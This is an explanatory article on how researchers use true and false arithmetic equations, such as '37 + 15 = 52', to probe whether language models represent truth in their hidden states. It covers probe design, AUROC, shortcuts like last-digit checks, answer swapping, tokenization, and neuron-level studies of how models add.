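# Using true and false arithmetic statements to study how language models represent mathematical facts

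## Why equations are used to study truth inside a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Internally it works on long lists of numbers, and over the past few years researchers have looked for a place in those numbers, if there is one, where true sentences part from false ones. Most of them have used sentences of fact, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Some now use *arithmetic statements*, which are complete equations or comparisons whose truth anyone can settle by calculation. Here are two:

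- 37 + 15 = 52.
- 37 + 15 = 54.

The first equation is true and the second is false, but they differ in only one digit. A model's internal numbers will differ a little between the two because the text differs. Researchers want to know whether part of that difference corresponds to truth, so that "8 + 6 = 14" and "70 − 9 = 61" fall on the same side as the first equation, and "8 + 6 = 15" falls on the same side as the second.

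### How an equation becomes a vector

The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split numbers. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, splits them into single digits, so 37 becomes a 3 followed by a 7 (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, 2025).

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes this process compactly. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network, works on one token's vector at a time. The layer then adds its output to the vector it received. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and its value for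 one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

That leaves many hidden states to choose from, and researchers usually choose the one at the full stop. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at the 37 can't contain anything about the 15, and only the one at the last token can draw on the whole equation. Experiments with factual statements also support this choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". They then replaced single hidden states with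 those from the same prompt about Toronto, a technique called *patching*, and checked whether the answer moved towards TRUE. As expected, it moved when they replaced hidden states over the city's name or at the point where the model was about to answer. But it also moved when they replaced those over the end of the statement and its full stop, which indicates that these hidden states contain information about the sentence as a whole that the model later uses.

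The full stop also prevents a classifier from partly succeeding just by telling 52 and 54 apart, which it could do if the last token were part of the number. Both equations now end in the same token, so the vectors at that token are identical before the first layer, and any later difference must have come through attention from earlier in the equation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) checked this on factual sentences in six small models. When he left the full stop out, true and false sentences were already slightly separable before any layer had run.

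### Probes, truth directions and AUROC

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, where a classifier infers from fMRI data what information the brain represents at a given moment. Language models are easier to study this way because researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly.

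The standard probe for truth is logistic:

p = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The hidden state is h, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ converts that total into a number between 0 and 1, and this number, p, is the estimated probability that the statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train a probe of this kind at every layer, after subtracting the average hidden state of the training set to centre the data on zero. Training adjusts w step by step to make p high for true statements and low for false ones. The trained w is the *truth direction*. The further a hidden state lies along it, the higher p is.

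An invented example with only two numbers per hidden state is enough to show how this works. The four points below represent four statements, and their average is already zero.

| Statement | Truth | h | w·h with w = (1, 0) | p | w·h with w = (1, 1) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | true | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | true | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 + 3 = 6 | false | (−1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.73 |
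| 4 + 4 = 7 | false | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0.12 | −3 | 0.05 |

The direction (1, 0) puts both true statements above both false ones. The direction (1, 1) does worse because it puts "4 + 4 = 8" below "2 + 3 = 6". Researchers usually express the difference as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Of the four true–false pairs here, (1, 0) puts all four in the right order, for an AUROC of 1.0, and (1, 1) puts three in the right order, for 0.75. With a cut-off at p = 0.5, however, (1, 1) classifies only two of the four statements correctly, an accuracy no better than guessing. The choice of cut-off doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

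An AUROC below 0.5 means that the direction tends to score false statements above true ones. In the example, (0, 1) has an AUROC of 0.25, and reversing it to (0, −1) gives 0.75. This happens in real models too. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On sentences containing "not", the probes had AUROCs close to 0 because they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones.

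Marks and Tegmark also find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from the average of the true ones, which requires no step-by-step training. For the four points, this gives the direction (3, −1), along which both true statements score 5 and both false ones score −5.

A real probe has far more freedom to fit its training data than this toy example. Poulis and colleagues train on 700 equations at a time with 4,096 weights to set, so some direction will separate the equations under almost any labeling, even a random one. They therefore test the probe on 300 statements not used in training. Even then, a high score may only reflect surface differences between the true and false equations. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little until one knows how well the input text alone predicts the label.

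In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would have a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, then a model that distinguishes the two can predict the following text a little better. They trained a one-layer toy model on data arranged this way. It memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later came to separate true from false along a line. They also report signs of the same pattern in full-sized pretrained models. The toy model relies on memorised facts, though, whereas a language model may have to calculate a sum such as 37 + 15.

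### The trouble with factual statements

A dataset needs hundreds or thousands of test sentences, and not all of them are as clear-cut as "The city of Paris is in France."

A language model may never have learned the fact that a test sentence states. Vicidomini had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete 200 prompts from CounterFact, a widely used collection of factual sentences, and it produced the right fact 64 times, or 32%. That is a lower bound on the share of facts the model has stored, since a model can have a fact stored and still continue the sentence some other way. A linear probe on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model does reproduce, and 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact. A reader couldn't tell from the second score alone whether the model represents truth poorly or just lacks the facts.

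Someone also has to decide which statements are true. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark kept their main datasets to simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements, and they acknowledge that the larger collections they borrowed as extra tests include ambiguous, malformed and controversial ones. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used Gemini-3-Pro to generate about 1,200 claims for each of four kinds of truth, half of them true, then removed the poor and ambiguous ones by hand. Even careful collections can contain debatable labels. Bürger and colleagues use one that labels "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy" as true, which is reasonable, although Italy only became a unified state in 1861. Labels also go out of date. "The currency of Croatia is the kuna" was true until the end of 2022, so training text that spans that date contains plenty of support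 for both answers.

### What arithmetic removes and what it leaves

A program can label equations as true or false. It adds 37 and 15, compares the sum with the stated result, and records "true" or "false". Any equation between particular whole numbers can be checked this way with a calculator. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to prove that no program can correctly sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false. Those sentences include general claims, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". If addition is the only operation, a program can settle even the general claims.

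Equations are also easy to generate in large numbers. The collections that Bürger and colleagues use have 186 statements about chemical symbols and 164 about classes of animals. Two-digit numbers alone give 8,100 ordered pairs to add, and three-digit numbers give 810,000. Each pair gives one true equation and any number of false ones. Only single-digit addition is short of examples, since it has just 100 ordered pairs.

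The third advantage is control over difficulty. Poulis and colleagues vary the number of operations, from "37 + 15 = 52" through "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" to "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Researchers can also vary the length of the numbers. According to the survey of earlier work in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models' accuracy drops quickly as numbers get longer and carries accumulate (a *carry* is the 1 that passes to the next column when the digits of a column sum to 10 or more). The same survey points out that a wrong answer to a word problem could come from the language, the planning or the calculation; a bare equation has far fewer sources of error besides the calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to vary the length of the numbers while keeping the operations fixed. The method starts from expressions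 with two to six operations on six-digit numbers, substitutes five-, four- and three-digit numbers without changing the structure of the expression, and uses a program to recompute each answer. Any fall in accuracy with longer numbers then can't come from a difference in structure. The paper uses questions rather than true-or-false statements, but the method would work for those too.

A researcher can always check whether an equation is true, but the model may not be able to do the sum. Vicidomini names arithmetic as the natural next test of his factual results. He expects models of up to about 3 billion parameters to manage single-digit sums and little else, and he wants their accuracy on sums measured before anyone interprets their hidden states.

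The notation must also be specified, because an equation's truth can depend on it. "7 + 5 = 12" is true in base ten but false in base eight, where the sum is written 14. "2 + 3 × 4 = 14" is true if multiplication is done first but false if the operations are done from left to right. Whether "10 / 3 = 3.33" is true depends on the rounding convention. Poulis and colleagues avoid the last two problems by putting brackets in their longer expressions and using only divisions with whole-number results.

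Frequency is harder to control for. "2 + 2 = 4" appears all over the internet, "37 + 15 = 52" far less often, and a model may have stored the first as a phrase. A probe could then be detecting familiar text instead of true text. Factual sentences have the same weakness. Marks and Tegmark found that for sentences placing a city in a country, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the sentence correlated at 0.85. For the versions with "not", the correlation was −0.63, so researchers can at least separate the two. For sums, Vicidomini proposes changing the operator and keeping the numbers the same, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", because changing the result can prompt the model to complete a memorised string. Longer numbers probably help too, since few of the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers can be common in any model's training text.

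### Four things a model might encode

If a probe finds something about arithmetic in a hidden state, it might be any of at least four things, which people easily confuse.

| What the probe reads | What the model processes | Right label |
|---|---|---|
| The operands | "37 + 15 =" | 37 and 15 |
| The correct result | "37 + 15 =" | 52 |
| *Statement truth* | "37 + 15 = 54." | false |
| *Output correctness* | "37 + 15 =", after which the model writes 52 | correct |

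Statement truth applies to an equation someone else wrote, whereas output correctness applies to the model's own answer. The two labels in the table differ even though the sum is the same, so a probe for one cannot replace a probe for the other.

Sun and colleagues measured three of the four in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers, chosen so that the model got half of them wrong, and read the hidden state at the equals sign. By layer 5 of 26, probes could recover each digit of the operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could read the first digit of the correct result only much later, reaching over 90% accuracy in the deep layers, and the first digit of the model's own answer followed a similar pattern. Probes for output correctness, also judged on the first digit, passed 90% in the later layers,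 where guessing would give 50%. The delay suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves, since they should then have succeeded at layer 5, where the operands were already available.

None of this concerns the truth of statements, because a prompt that stops at the equals sign is not a statement. Poulis and colleagues probe complete equations, but do not look at the models' answers.

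A model can represent the correct result without representing statement truth. Suppose a model stores the correct result and the stated result separately and never compares them. Any linear score is then a sum of two parts, one from each result. Take two true equations, 37 + 15 = 52 and 37 + 17 = 54, and two false ones, 37 + 15 = 54 and 37 + 17 = 52. Both pairs contain the same correct results and the same stated results, so their total scores are equal. The AUROC on these four equations is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever the weights. If the dataset offers no easier clue, a linear probe can read statement truth only if the model has already compared the two results.

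A statement's truth can also be confused with the model's own verdict when someone asks it whether an equation is right. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that predicted whether the model would support or oppose statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." This direction aligned almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.995) with one that separated true from false claims about the order of letters in the alphabet, and they report similar alignment for equations like "1 + 2 = 4". When they pushed the hidden states along it, the model's answers to factual questions changed, even where that made them wrong. The direction therefore seems to represent whether the model agrees with a statement more than whether the statement is true. Models judge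 nearly all easy sums correctly, so researchers can distinguish verdict from truth only by using equations that a model misjudges.

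## Building true and false equations without giving the answer away

A probe trained to separate true equations from false ones may learn a difference other than truth. If every false answer in the training set were odd and every true one even, a probe that detected only odd numbers would score perfectly. The hard part of building a dataset is therefore making false equations that look just like true ones.

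### A typical recipe

Poulis and colleagues describe their method in enough detail to follow it step by step. For their simplest set, with one operation per equation, a program does the following:

1. It draws two whole numbers between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and one of the four basic operations. Suppose it gets 37, 15 and addition. (It keeps a division only if the result is a whole number.)
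2. It computes the correct result, 52.
3. For a true equation, it prints that result. For a false one, it draws an offset of 1 to 10 in either direction and adds it, so an offset of +2 gives "37 + 15 = 54".
4. It repeats this until it has 1,000 equations, half of them true.
5. It sets aside 300 equations for testing and leaves 700 for training.

The offsets are small so that the false answers aren't obvious. In "37 + 15 = 900", for example, the size of the answer is enough to show that the equation is false. The offsets are also both positive and negative. If false answers were always too high, they would be larger on average than true ones, and a probe could beat chance using only the size of the stated answer.

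Balancing true and false equations matters mostly when a probe is scored by accuracy. If 900 of the 1,000 equations were true, a probe that labeled every equation true would be right 90% of the time, although its AUROC would still be 0.5. True and false equations should also be balanced within each operation, since otherwise the division sign, for example, could be a clue to the label.

A test set of 300 equations also limits how precisely AUROC can be measured. By the standard formula for chance variation in AUROC, a probe with no information will score between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 19 out of 20 such tests, so a score of 0.55 on one set of this size is very weak evidence that a probe can tell true equations from false ones.

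Division fits the recipe badly. (The figures here and those below for the other operations are calculated from the recipe, assuming operands from 1 to 99. Poulis and colleagues don't report them.) Only 473 of the 9,801 ordered pairs of operands divide evenly, and in 197 of those the divisor is 1 or the two numbers are equal. Most quotients are so small that subtracting an offset of up to 10 often gives a negative number. Unless the program prevents this, a fifth of the false divisions will have negative answers, like "12 / 4 = −5", which a probe could identify as false without any division. The pairs should also be drawn without replacement, because if a quarter of the 1,000 equations are divisions drawn independently from those 473 pairs, about 55 of the 250 will reuse an earlier pair, and some pairs will end up in both the training and the test set.

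### What the last digit gives away

For addition, the shortcut is to check the last digit. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands. Since 7 + 5 ends in 2, 37 + 15 must also end in 2, so 54 is wrong. Of the 20 possible offsets, only −10 and +10 leave the last digit unchanged. Checking the last digit alone would therefore accept every true equation and reject 90% of the false ones, giving 95% accuracy on a balanced set.

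A cruder check looks only at whether the answer should be odd or even. Ten of the 20 offsets are odd and switch the answer between odd and even, so this check catches half of the false equations and is right 75% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the other check.

A probe could therefore reach 0.95 on addition even if the hidden state didn't represent the whole sum. This is a realistic worry because language models seem to represent digits separately. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to read numbers below 2,000 from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes that read one digit at a time got every digit right for 91% and 92% of numbers in the two models, while probes that read the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

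Models also appear to compute the digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to one digit position. They ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the "units" neurons with their activity on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model's answer became 573. The same replacement changed only the last digit in 51% of their addition problems, none of which involved a carry. A model with such neurons may well be able to detect a wrong last digit while getting the rest of the sum wrong.

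The obvious fix is to use only offsets of −10 and +10, which give "37 + 15 = 42" and "37 + 15 = 62". The last digit is then always right, so checking it does no better than guessing. But every false answer now has a wrong tens digit, so a probe could succeed by checking that digit alone, although this is harder because the check has to include the carry. Another option is to make half of the false answers wrong only in the units digit and half wrong only in the tens digit. A check of either digit alone would then be right 75% of the time.

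False answers with a correct last digit are also closer to the mistakes that models make. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B seven numbers to add, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, they say, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Changing the correct answer by 1 to 9 therefore produces an error that this model rarely made.

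### Clues in the stated answer

The last-digit check requires the operands, but in some datasets the stated answer alone is a clue to whether the equation is true. Multiplication under the recipe above is an example. A product is odd only if both operands are odd, so about three-quarters of true products are even, compared with half of false answers. Labeling even answers true and odd answers false, without looking at the left side of the equation, would be right for about 62% of a balanced set of multiplications.

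A narrow range of answers can have the same effect. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) use eight sentence templates to build short word problems around sums like 5 + 8 = 13, with single-digit operands and two-digit results. Each wrong answer is another number from 10 to 19. Two single digits never add up to 19, so an answer of 19 is always false. Low answers are also true more often than high ones, because nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10 and only one adds up to 18. If all 45 pairs and all wrong answers are equally likely, a rule that accepts any answer up to 14 is right about 65% of the time.

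Their problems also give the result twice, once in the equation and once in a closing sentence about, for example, how many apples Jane has. In the main versions, only one of the two numbers is wrong, so a reader can find the error by comparing them, without doing the addition. Bertolazzi and colleagues wanted to trace how models detect errors, so they compared each faulty problem with a correct version of the same problem. The uneven answers matter much less in this comparison than they would for a probe trained on the whole collection.

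### Swapping the answers

Swapping the answers of two true equations produces two false ones and removes every clue that comes from the stated answer alone. For example, swapping the answers in 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 6 = 8 gives 3 + 4 = 8 and 2 + 6 = 7. Across the four equations, each operand and each answer appears once in a true equation and once in a false one.

One can prove that this defeats a certain kind of linear probe. Suppose that the hidden state at the full stop contains only separate copies of the three numbers. It is then a sum of three vectors: one depends on the first operand a, one on the second operand b, and one on the stated answer c. A linear probe takes the dot product of its weights with this sum, which is the same as taking three dot products and adding them up. Its score must therefore have the form

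score = f(a) + g(b) + h(c)

where f, g and h can be any functions whatever (h is no longer the hidden state here). The four equations get these scores:

| Equation | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7 | true | f(3) + g(4) + h(7) |
| 2 + 6 = 8 | true | f(2) + g(6) + h(8) |
| 3 + 4 = 8 | false | f(3) + g(4) + h(8) |
| 2 + 6 = 7 | false | f(2) + g(6) + h(7) |

The two true scores and the two false scores have the same total, f(3) + f(2) + g(4) + g(6) + h(7) + h(8). If some cut-off t separated them, with both true scores above t and both false scores at or below it, the true scores would total more than 2t and the false ones at most 2t. The totals are equal, so no such cut-off exists.

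The first true equation scores higher than the first false one only if h(7) is greater than h(8), and the second true equation scores higher than the second false one only if h(8) is greater than h(7). These two comparisons cancel, as do the other two between a true and a false equation, so the AUROC on the four equations is exactly 0.5. AUROC is a better measure here than accuracy, because a score of this form can still classify three of the four equations correctly with a well-chosen cut-off.

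Training a logistic probe doesn't separate the true equations from the false ones either. With all weights at zero, the probe gives every equation a probability of one half. The training update then adds a multiple of each true equation's hidden state to the weights and subtracts the same multiple of each false one's. Over a complete set of swaps these changes cancel, and because the training objective is convex, no other weights do better than zero. Subtracting the average false hidden state from the average true one, as Marks and Tegmark do, also gives a vector of zeros.

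A linear probe that succeeds on swapped data must therefore use more than separate copies of the inputs. Even the correct sum of the left side would not be enough if the model stored it separately from the stated answer, as in the earlier example of 37 + 15 and 37 + 17.

Separate copies of the operands are a serious alternative explanation, because hidden states do contain such copies. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested Ouro and Qwen2.5 models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on bare additions. An ordinary linear probe could read the last digits of both operands from the hidden state at the prompt's last token with 96% to 100% accuracy.

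However, the proof does not rule out that the model mixed the inputs without doing any arithmetic. Suppose that one entry in the hidden state is +1 when the first operand is 3 and the answer is 7, or when the first operand is 2 and the answer is 8, and −1 for the other two combinations. This entry separates the four equations perfectly, but it ignores the second operand, so it does not represent addition. Such mixtures can be rich enough for a probe to read almost anything from them. At the token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the result of a small sum or difference, Merin could read four arbitrary functions of the two operands with 99% to 100% accuracy, as easily as the sum itself. Merin concludes that beating a probe on copies shows only that the model has combined the inputs, and that further tests are needed to tell a mixture from a calculation. The proof also covers only linear probes, because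 a small neural network used as a probe can combine separate copies by itself.

Swapping answers between equations doesn't by itself fix the last digit, since "3 + 4 = 8" still ends in the wrong one. Swapping answers that differ by ten keeps the last digit correct. For example, swapping the answers of 37 + 15 = 52 and 24 + 18 = 42 gives the false equations 37 + 15 = 42 and 24 + 18 = 52. All four answers end in 2, as they should, and 42 and 52 each appear once in a true equation and once in a false one. The two equations need to have similar sums, because swapping the answers of 3 + 4 and 98 + 97 would produce "3 + 4 = 195", which a rough estimate is enough to reject.

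The four equations of a swap also have to go into the training set together or into the test set together. If "37 + 15 = 52" is in the training set and "37 + 15 = 42" is in the test set, a probe that has learned to associate 37 and 15 with truth will get the test equation wrong, and its score can fall below chance for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Merin does the same with word problems, keeping all questions built on one template together so that the probe is always tested on unfamiliar kinds of problem. There are few sums of one-digit numbers, so holding out whole groups quickly uses them up.

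### How models split numbers into tokens

Two equations that look matched on paper may not be matched for a model, because models split numbers into tokens differently. Qwen 2.5, like Gemma 2, gives every digit its own token, so 578 is three tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. For longer numbers, according to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000 becomes 100 followed by 0, and 12345 becomes 123 followed by 45. The place value of a token therefore depends on the number's length. For example, 123 stands for 123,000 in 123456 but 12,300 in 12345.

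How a model splits numbers into tokens affects how well it adds. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which grouping digits in threes from the left reduced accuracy and single-digit tokens gave consistently better results. Two models may therefore differ in how well they add partly because they split numbers differently.

Tokenization also affects which equations form a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in a single token. In Llama 3, every false version of "37 + 15 = 52" forms a minimal pair with the true one, since the stated answer is always one token. In Gemma 2, each digit is a token, so "37 + 15 = 54" changes one token but "37 + 15 = 61" changes two, and 11 of the 20 offsets give a minimal pair. A researcher who wants minimal pairs in both models has to change exactly one digit of the answer.

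True and false answers should also have the same number of digits. In Gemma 2, a false answer of 102 in place of 98 adds a token and moves the full stop one place to the right. Under the recipe of Poulis and colleagues, about 5% of false sums fall on the other side of 100 from the correct one. Nearly as many go up as down, so answer length barely predicts truth, but it does add a difference unrelated to truth. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the hidden states of numbers in six models of 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, and found that those for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were further apart than the numbers' sizes would predict. This held even in Llama 3, where each number is a single token, so choosing a model with longer tokens doesn't remove the problem.

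### Which token to probe

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. In Gemma 2, researchers can read the hidden state at four positions near the end of the false equation "37 + 15 = 54."

| Probed token | Text up to that point | What a probe can look for |
|---|---|---|
| = | 37 + 15 = | operands, correct result, the model's own coming answer |
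| 5 | 37 + 15 = 5 | whether the first digit of the stated answer is right |
| 4 | 37 + 15 = 54 | statement truth, mixed with the digit 4 itself |
| . | 37 + 15 = 54. | statement truth |

The true and the false equation are identical up to the equals sign, so the model's hidden state at that point is the same for both, and no probe there can tell them apart. The equals sign is the right place to study what the model has computed before it sees or writes an answer, which is why Sun and colleagues read the hidden state there.

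How much of the result to expect at the equals sign depends on how the model tokenizes numbers. Llama 3 has to produce a three-digit result in one step, whereas Gemma and Mistral write the hundreds digit first and can leave the rest for later. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes probes on sums of several numbers, applied just before each model began its answer. The probes could read all three digits of the result with high accuracy in Llama 3, but only the hundreds digit in Gemma and Mistral, where accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer. Failing to find the whole result at the equals sign in Gemma therefore wouldn't show that the model can't add.

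In digit-by-digit models, the point at which an equation becomes false also varies. "37 + 15 = 62" becomes false at the 6, but "37 + 15 = 54" becomes false only at the 4. A probe on the first digit of the answer would therefore detect errors like the first but could not detect errors like the second. In Llama 3, both equations become false at the same token.

Probing the last digit instead of the full stop would let the digit itself affect the result. Marks and Tegmark had the same problem with factual sentences. When they used the last word, the hidden states sometimes grouped by that word, so that all the sentences ending in "China" were together whether they were true or not.

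The full stop avoids this, provided it has its own token. It does in Llama 3.1 8B, because according to *IGC* the number tokens contain only digits. But a full stop after a digit could also be a decimal point, and nothing in the text up to there rules out "52." continuing as "52.5". Poulis and colleagues tested whether the final mark matters in a related case. They put a question about correctness before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then replaced the colon with a full stop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for the two versions were very similar, especially in the later layers.

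## What single-digit statements test

A probe may fail to classify "37 + 15 = 54" as false because the model can't add 37 and 15. That explanation is much less likely for *single-digit statements*, in which every operand is a single digit. Training text contains sums like 6 + 9 = 15 many times, and a competent model completes "6 + 9 =" correctly almost every time. If a probe on such a model still can't separate "6 + 9 = 15" from "6 + 9 = 16", either the model doesn't compare the stated answer with the correct one, or it doesn't represent the outcome in a form that a linear probe can detect.

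Single-digit statements should also require less computation. To check "37 + 15 = 52", the model may have to add two columns and carry between them. To check "6 + 9 = 15", it should only have to recall the sum, as it recalls that Paris is in France, and compare it with the stated answer. The design therefore assumes that the model has learned these sums and that it recalls them rather than calculating them.

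Testing a model on every single-digit sum takes only 100 short prompts, but published figures mostly cover wider ranges. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on numbers up to 300, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tested two older models on small and large sums.

| Model | Numbers in the sums | Correct | Source |
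|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | operands and result up to 99 | 8% | Baeumel and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | operands and result up to 99 | 97% | Baeumel and colleagues |
| GPT-J | operands 0 to 300 | 23% | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Pythia-6.9B | operands 0 to 300 | 30% | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | operands 0 to 300 | 97% | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | operands 0 to 300 | 97% | Nikankin and colleagues |

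The assumption looks safe for the Llama 3 models and GPT-NeoX-20B but doubtful for GPT-2 XL, so we could learn little from a failed probe on that model.

### How a model finds the answer

Whether models recall sums is harder to establish. Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether language models memorise arithmetic or have learned a procedure for it by examining individual neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. A neuron here is one unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It has an activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the results to the residual stream.

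They began with prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "226 − 68 =". They patched one attention head or one MLP at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect on the probabilities of both answers, r = 158 and r′ = 38:

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

P is the probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose the probability of 38 rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and the probability of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The first fraction is then 1 and the second is 2, so E is 1.5. Components with a high average E matter most for the answer.

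Six attention heads were enough for addition. Three heads served all four operations, and each copied the first operand, the operator or the second operand to the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer, and a linear probe at the equals sign could read it accurately only from about layer 16 of 32. When Nikankin and colleagues repeated the replacement one neuron at a time, they found that few neurons mattered. The model still favoured the correct answer when they kept only the 200 most important neurons (about 1.5%) in each of these later layers and fixed the others at their average activation.

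They next recorded how strongly each important neuron responded to every pair of operands. Many neurons followed a rule that a person can recognise:

- One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- Another, in layer 31, responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place.
- A neuron in layer 17 responds when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 5.
- A neuron in layer 30 responds when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and raises the score of 0.

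A program compared the neurons with a long list of such rules. It counted a match when the rule predicted at least 60% of the prompts that a neuron responded to most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The percentage depends on the list, which Nikankin and colleagues drew up after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that human ideas of what counts as a rule may have shaped the list.

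None of these rules can determine the answer alone, but several together can. For example, three hypothetical neurons might all respond to "6 + 9 =". If one adds a point to every number from 10 to 19, another to every odd number, and the third to every multiple of 5, only 15 gets all three points.

| Possible answer | From 10 to 19 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
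| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 15 gets all three points. When a model converts scores to probabilities, each extra point makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, so 15 is already the most likely answer, and more neurons would widen the gap. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

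Two removal experiments support the account. The first switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. On prompts to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because the neurons for other rules still pushed the model towards the correct answer. The second experiment switched off the neurons that best matched the rules that applied to each prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that didn't apply.

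Nikankin and colleagues, however, used operands from 0 to 300. Only 100 of the 90,601 ordered pairs in that range, or about 0.1%, consist of two single digits, and the researchers don't report a separate result for them. The experiments are good evidence about sums like 226 + 68, and it is a plausible guess that Llama 3 8B finds the answer to 6 + 9 in the same way.

### Evidence since 2024

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) examines single digits most closely, using "3+5=" as its worked example. Interfering with one attention head greatly reduced accuracy on single-digit sums and differences. The paper then compares how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer with and without the interference to identify the neurons that depend on that head. The head's effect on accuracy fits the picture of a few heads bringing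 the operands together, but it doesn't rule out recall, because a model needs both numbers in one place whether it computes 3 + 5 or looks up the answer.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons are important when a problem is written in different formats. They gave three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. In Llama 3 8B, the same set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model failed on an equation but solved the same problem in another format, the researchers copied the activations of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

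The copied activations come from layers where the model is already producing its answer, so the result shows that the same neurons produce the answer in every format but explains little about why the first attempt failed. It is still evidence against the idea that the model has merely memorised strings of the form "a + b = c", at least for the answers up to 999 that Naganna and colleagues studied.

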